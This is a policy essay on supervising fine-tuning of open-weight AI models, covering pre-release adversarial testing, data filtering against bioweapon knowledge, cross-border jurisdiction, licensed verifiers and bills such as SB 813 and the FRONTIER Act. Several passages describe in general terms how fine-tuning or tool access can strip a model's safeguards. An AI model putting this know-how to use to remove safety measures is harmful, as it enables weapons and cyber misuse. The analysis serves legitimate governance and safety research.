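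Both companies compared their model with what was already available. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total danger grows with each release. A supervisor could prevent this by also setting an absolute limit, such as the amount of help with a biological weapon that no released model may give after fine-tuning.

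Testing of this kind is already partly a legal duty in Europe. Providers of models with systemic risk must run adversarial tests, even if they publish the weights. The Commission's guidelines say that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change after a modification above the one-third threshold. This implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications, which include nearly all fine-tuning. In the US, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

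### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, which would leave less for a fine-tuner to uncover. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and, for some of them, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on that subject.

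The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the research. According to its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. The institute says attackers can undo current versions of those later defences in minutes with a few dozen examples.

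This is a large improvement, but it doesn't protect a model permanently. The biggest attack in the study took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or less than nine hours on one H100. The attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough good text on the subject, not paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker could avoid fine-tuning by connecting the model to a collection of scientific papers.

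Anthropic reported a related experiment in 2025, in which filtering the training data cut a model's score above random guessing by a third on questions about dangerous weapons and left useful abilities intact. Thinking Machines considers the approach promising for biology, because much of the knowledge there consists of specific experimental findings that a model can learn only by reading them. It concedes that a capable model may be able to work out what the developer removed.

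Filtering seems less suited to preventing cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as writing and repairing programs, and few developers would sell a model that couldn't code. A duty to filter would therefore help most against biological weapons, and it wouldn't affect models that are already public.

### What a test before release cannot foresee

A tester can try only the fine-tuning methods that exist at the time. Somebody may later find a better method or publish a dataset that teaches a skill the tester had no way to train. A fine-tuner can also merge the model with another, train it on the answers of a stronger model released a year later, or give it tools that didn't exist during testing. Williams and colleagues accept that an original developer is unlikely to predict every risky modification. They suggest a safety margin, under which the developer would release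 a model only if it stayed acceptable after somewhat more improvement than the tests achieved.

Releasing a model in stages gives testers more time, but it doesn't make the published file any harder to misuse. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, and Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Staged release would be useful for supervision only if the test results from each stage could stop the next one.

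A tester's mistake is also harder to correct than a host's, because the developer can't recall published weights, though the UK AI Security Institute says halting downloads may still slow a model's spread. Pre-release testing should therefore be stricter for models whose weights will be public, and an independent tester should be able to fine-tune the model, not just prompt it.

### One model, several countries

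Suppose a fine-tuner in Brazil uses an American host to train a Chinese open-weight model, then uploads the result to a hub based in France. Each country can most easily give orders to the person or company in its territory.

| | What they know or hold | Whose law applies most directly | What an authority there could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | The purpose, the data and the finished weights | Brazil | A search, a fine or deletion of the model |
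| Host | The customer's account and the training run | United States | Release of records or closure of the account |
| Hub | The published file and the uploader's account | France and the EU | Removal of a file that breaks the law |

The EU AI Act could also apply to the Brazilian fine-tuner, because the upload places the model on the EU market, but only if the fine-tuning was large enough to make them a provider. The Commission's guidelines treat the uploader, not the hub, as the provider. The hub must act when someone notifies it of illegal content, but a text model without safeguards isn't illegal in itself, so a notice might have no effect. If the model is a tool for making child abuse images, a person in England who downloads it may commit an offence there, even though nobody in England trained or published it.

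The host's position is less clear. The Commission says that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, control of the weights may help determine who modified it. If OpenAI trained its own model on a customer's data and kept the weights, the Commission might regard OpenAI as the modifier. If a separate company such as Thinking Machines trains a Llama model and then lets the customer download the result, control passes from that company to the customer. The guidelines call for case-by-case judgement. American export law might also apply to some unpublished weights abroad, but not to published ones.

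MacCarthy argues that a country can still enforce a ban through the companies on its territory, because most users depend on a hub or a cloud provider. He thinks the real gap in enforcement is offshore, and proposes cooperating with China and making compliance a condition of access to the American market. That condition would matter to a company that wants American customers, but it would give no leverage over a fine-tuner who has nothing to sell or someone in a country that protects them.

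Even cooperating countries often share evidence slowly. Brazilian police may need the American host's records to prove who trained the model, and French officials may need Brazil's help to identify the uploader. Requests under the usual legal treaties often take months, while other people can copy the model within hours of its upload.

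## Who would supervise, who would pay and who objects

Police and courts mostly act after somebody has published a dangerous model. An independent supervisor would routinely read hosts' logs, test derivatives, hear appeals and decide which fine-tuned models need a closer look. Regulators in two older industries already do similar work on products that one company designed and another altered.

### How aviation and medicine handle alterations

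In the United States and the EU, nobody may use an aircraft commercially until the regulator has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. According to Williams and colleagues, another company that wants to change the design, for example by fitting winglets that save fuel, applies for a supplemental type certificate. It tests the altered aircraft and documents how the change affects performance and safety. The regulator then approves the combination of winglets and aircraft, not the winglets alone. Changes with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength or reliability get lighter treatment, while a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may need a new type certificate.

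Much of aviation's approach would suit fine-tuning. The company that makes the change does the testing, so the manufacturer doesn't have to predict every modification. Approving a combination makes sense for adapters, which do nothing without a base model. Aviation regulators also classify changes by their effect on the aircraft, whereas the EU's one-third test classifies fine-tuning by how much computing it took. Under an aviation-style rule, fine-tuning on ten examples would count as a major change if it removed a model's safeguards. But the effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict. An engineer can usually tell in advance that new seat covers won't affect the wings, while even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. A supervisor would therefore need at least a quick test before classifying any fine-tuning as minor.

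Medicines law offers a cheaper test. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the United States, this includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner could show that a derivative meets the same safety benchmarks as its base model. This works only if the base model was acceptable. A derivative of GLM-5.3 could match the original's safety scores and still be easy to misuse. Drug regulators avoid this problem because they have already approved the original, but no government routinely approves AI models.

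The EU and UK require approval before a major change to a medicine already on sale, but only a notification for a minor one. A supervisor of fine-tuning could use the same system. A hospital that trained an adapter on its own records might send in a hash and some test scores and carry on, while a company that trained a model to break into computers would have to wait for approval.

Enforcement is the part of aviation and drug regulation that is hardest to apply to fine-tuning. Altered aircraft need airports and drugs need pharmacies, so inspectors can check them there, but someone with a fine-tuned model needs only a computer to run it.

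### Five candidates

The table compares the bodies that might do the work.

| Candidate | What it could see | What it could do | Who would pay | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Published models, and private records if a law allows | Whatever the law permits, including fines | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The same government promotes its own AI industry |
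| Licensed private verifier | What the client must show it by contract or law | Report the client to the government | Usually the client | A strict verifier may lose the client |
| Industry body | What members agree to share | Expel members or refuse them services | Members | Large members can write rules that suit them |
| Model hub | Uploaded files and account records | Label, restrict or remove a file | The hub's customers and investors | More models attract more users |
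| International organisation | What member states let it inspect | Mostly publish findings and ask states to act | Member states | The biggest contributors have the most influence |

Only a government body could compel an unwilling fine-tuner to let inspectors examine their machines, and it would need a law that hardly any country has. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test published models but are not regulators. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and decides whether Z.ai may buy American chips. A Chinese developer that got a bad result from CAISI would have reason to doubt the agency's motives, even if the tests were sound.

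A hub can act fastest on a published derivative and needs no new law to do it. Tse and colleagues write that hosting platforms are "where oversight actually happens". But hubs see a model only after someone has trained it, and they don't always act quickly. Hugging Face left thousands of models of real people online for more than a week after journalists reported them.

An industry body would resemble the software companies' licence auditors and, like them, would depend on its members. It could help hosts warn each other about banned customers, if competition law allowed.

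An international organisation would have no access in countries that refused to join, so it is better placed to write common tests than to carry out inspections. American and European aviation regulators already accept many of each other's approvals with little further review, so a company doesn't have to pay for the same tests twice. A similar arrangement for AI models would need agreement on how much risk is too much. Tse and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel that called in July 2026 for shared risk thresholds.

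No candidate combines access, legal power and independence. A mixed system seems more promising, in which private verifiers do the testing, hubs report what people upload, and a public body can act on the results.

### Verifiers under licence

American lawmakers have mostly chosen private verifiers. Fathom, which promotes the idea, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government decides what safety outcomes AI systems must achieve, and competing licensed organisations check whether they do. AI companies opt in because they want a trusted signal and clearer legal duties.

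California adopted a mild version of third-party supervision on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and doesn't require any company to hire one. CIO Dive reports that a second law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813's voluntary audits are open to fine-tuners as well as original developers. If someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of a model, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Under an earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Without that presumption, companies have less reason to volunteer for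 an audit.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require verification for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would have to give their verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. It could not stop a release itself, but would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

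Hardly any fine-tuner spends that much, so the verifiers would not examine other people's fine-tuning. But under the bill, if a developer starts offering fine-tuning of a frontier model or publishes its weights, that can count as a "substantial modification", and the developer then has to publish a new report on the risks. A verifier could therefore examine the developer's decision to allow fine-tuning.

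The other place is the section on emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, including versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was fine-tuning them alone. A hub that kept distributing the model for the developer after learning of the order might be bound, though the bill doesn't mention hubs.

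State proposals have the same focus. Illinois's SB 315 mandates third-party audits of frontier AI companies, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls*. A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Of the four schemes, only California's voluntary one clearly provides for fine-tuners.

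### Who pays the verifier

In most of these schemes, the company pays for its own assessment. SB 813 allows this at market rates and forbids any fee that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act would have each developer hire its own licensed verifier. Banning result-based fees stops a company from offering more money for a favorable report, but the verifier still knows that it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could go to a more generous agency.

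The federal bill includes some safeguards. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. Congress's audit office would review the market every year. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had passed proved inadequately protected.

However, victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier. They would have to prove wilful misconduct, with stronger evidence than most civil cases require, and could claim only for death or serious injury. The practical reason is that few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. But this leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contributed.

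Fine-tuning needs a much cheaper kind of audit, because many runs cost less than an hour of an auditor's time. In the earlier example, an auditing agent checked 100,000 hosted jobs a year and flagged about 1,055, nearly all harmless. If each automatic audit cost $1 and each flagged job took $300 of a person's time, the audits would cost $100,000 and the reviews about $316,000, or roughly $4 per job. These prices are guesses, but they suggest that reviewing false alarms would cost more than the automatic audits.

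A host could add $4 to its prices, but people who train on their own graphics cards don't use a host, and a registration fee would mostly discourage them from registering. Taxpayers or the original developers would have to pay for supervising them. The FRONTIER Act offers a small precedent for charging developers, since the Commerce Department would collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them.

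### Why anyone would agree

A company that sells fine-tuned models has several reasons to accept supervision. An insurer might charge less for an audited model, or refuse to cover an unaudited one. A developer might allow supervised fine-tuners to use a stronger model than it is willing to publish, perhaps through a hardware key server. In California, an audit could help the company defend itself in court.

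Government spending could be a stronger incentive than any of these. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. The government would also favour secure American open-weight models in its own purchasing. Hedlin mainly worries that China will otherwise supply the world with less safe models. But the criteria could include safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and government buyers could require anyone who fine-tunes a model for them to submit it for testing.

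Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime gains nothing from supervision, so a voluntary scheme would mainly cover people who were already careful. In theory, it could help investigators by shrinking the group they have to search. Suppose 10,000 people publish derivatives and 50 of them are malicious. If half of the honest people register, the malicious share of the unregistered group rises only from 0.5% to 1%. If 90% of them register, it rises to almost 5%. Even then, about 19 in 20 unregistered people would be honest, many of them presumably hobbyists who didn't want to fill in the form.

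Original developers and compute providers would bear costs and could lose customers to unsupervised rivals. A developer that gives its weights away has no revenue from fine-tuners to cover those costs, and its users can easily switch to another free model. Developers of closed models, by contrast, would benefit from burdens on open ones, which makes people suspicious of them. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, recounts that critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and said he favoured mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

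### The case against supervision

Supervision could obstruct research into the risks that might justify it. Qi et al. and Dombrowski et al. removed safeguards from models to measure the danger. If every such run needed approval, safety research would slow down while criminals carried on as before. A supervisor could give universities standing permission, but independent researchers might find it harder to get.

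Small companies would have similar trouble. *Responsibility follows control* warns that rules which only the largest AI companies can meet may protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer. Tse and colleagues, who favour more oversight, also list the spread of power beyond a few companies and countries as a benefit of open weights. They add that fine-tuning lets people adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect. People adapting a model to a language with few speakers probably have no budget for compliance.

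Inspection also removes one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model. As Hedlin notes, many companies want to train on proprietary data without letting it leave systems they control. Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs could reduce this conflict, but they are still expensive to use with the largest models. Until that changes, an inspector would sometimes have to read patient records or trade secrets, and a supervisor that kept copies would attract thieves.

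A government could also use this access for other purposes. Training data can reveal what a newspaper is investigating or whom a campaign group represents. China's rules on generative AI already focus on controlling content, so a Chinese supervisor with the right to read training data would presumably look for political offences as well as instructions for making weapons. A democracy could restrict its supervisor to a short list of dangers, require it to delete what it had read, and let people appeal to a judge, but a later government could remove those limits and continue the inspections.

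Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against its intruders in July 2026 shows the value of a model that a defender can run without permission. The company apparently didn't need to fine-tune the model, in which case supervision of fine-tuning alone would not have affected its response. But if GLM-5.2 had been as restrictive as the commercial models, an engineer could have trained the refusals away in minutes, and waiting a week for a supervisor's approval would have given the intruders more time. An emergency rule could let defenders fine-tune first and report it within a few days. Attackers could abuse that exception, but they would not ask for approval without it either.

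### The case for it

The argument for oversight begins with the fact that nobody can recall published weights or monitor their use centrally. On this point, Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework cites *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a March 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST. Ordinary monitoring relies on an operator who can see the system running, but the only such operator of a downloaded model may be the fine-tuner.

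Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to be more cautious before release. They judge a model by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what harm it would let them do, and how well society could withstand that harm. The first two raise more concern for an open model, because anyone can run it anywhere and the developer can't choose who uses it. So an ability that would be tolerable behind a company's controls may be too dangerous to publish. Open models can also help society withstand harm, since defenders can use them too, but only if defences improve faster than attacks.

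The framework partly addresses the complaint about burdens by matching oversight to capability. An open model that surpassed the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continued monitoring after release. A model on a par with them would need standard tests, and one well behind would need only simple tests and self-governance. If a supervisor treated derivatives in the same way, it could leave most hobbyists alone, because they tend to work with small models.

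The framework is weakest on enforcement. Tse and colleagues ask fine-tuners, hosts and other downstream companies to set up their own internal controls, but leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes after release. They would suspend any release that crossed a "red line", but Z.ai, which helped write that rule as one of the framework's two publishers, is also a leading developer of open-weight models and would have to apply the rule to itself.

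The two sides agree on more than it seems. *Responsibility follows control* also wants duties at each stage, with developers responsible for testing and release, hubs for showing where a file came from, and users for deliberate misuse. The two sides mainly disagree about when a government may block publication. The essay would require clear evidence that a release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, but expected one to do so eventually.

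For fine-tuning, the second condition is the harder one to meet. A supervisor might prove that a derivative was dangerous but be unable to show that blocking it would help, because anyone with the same base model and ten examples could make another. The evidence that blocking would help would be stronger for a derivative that had taken scarce data or months of skilled work, since few people could replace it.
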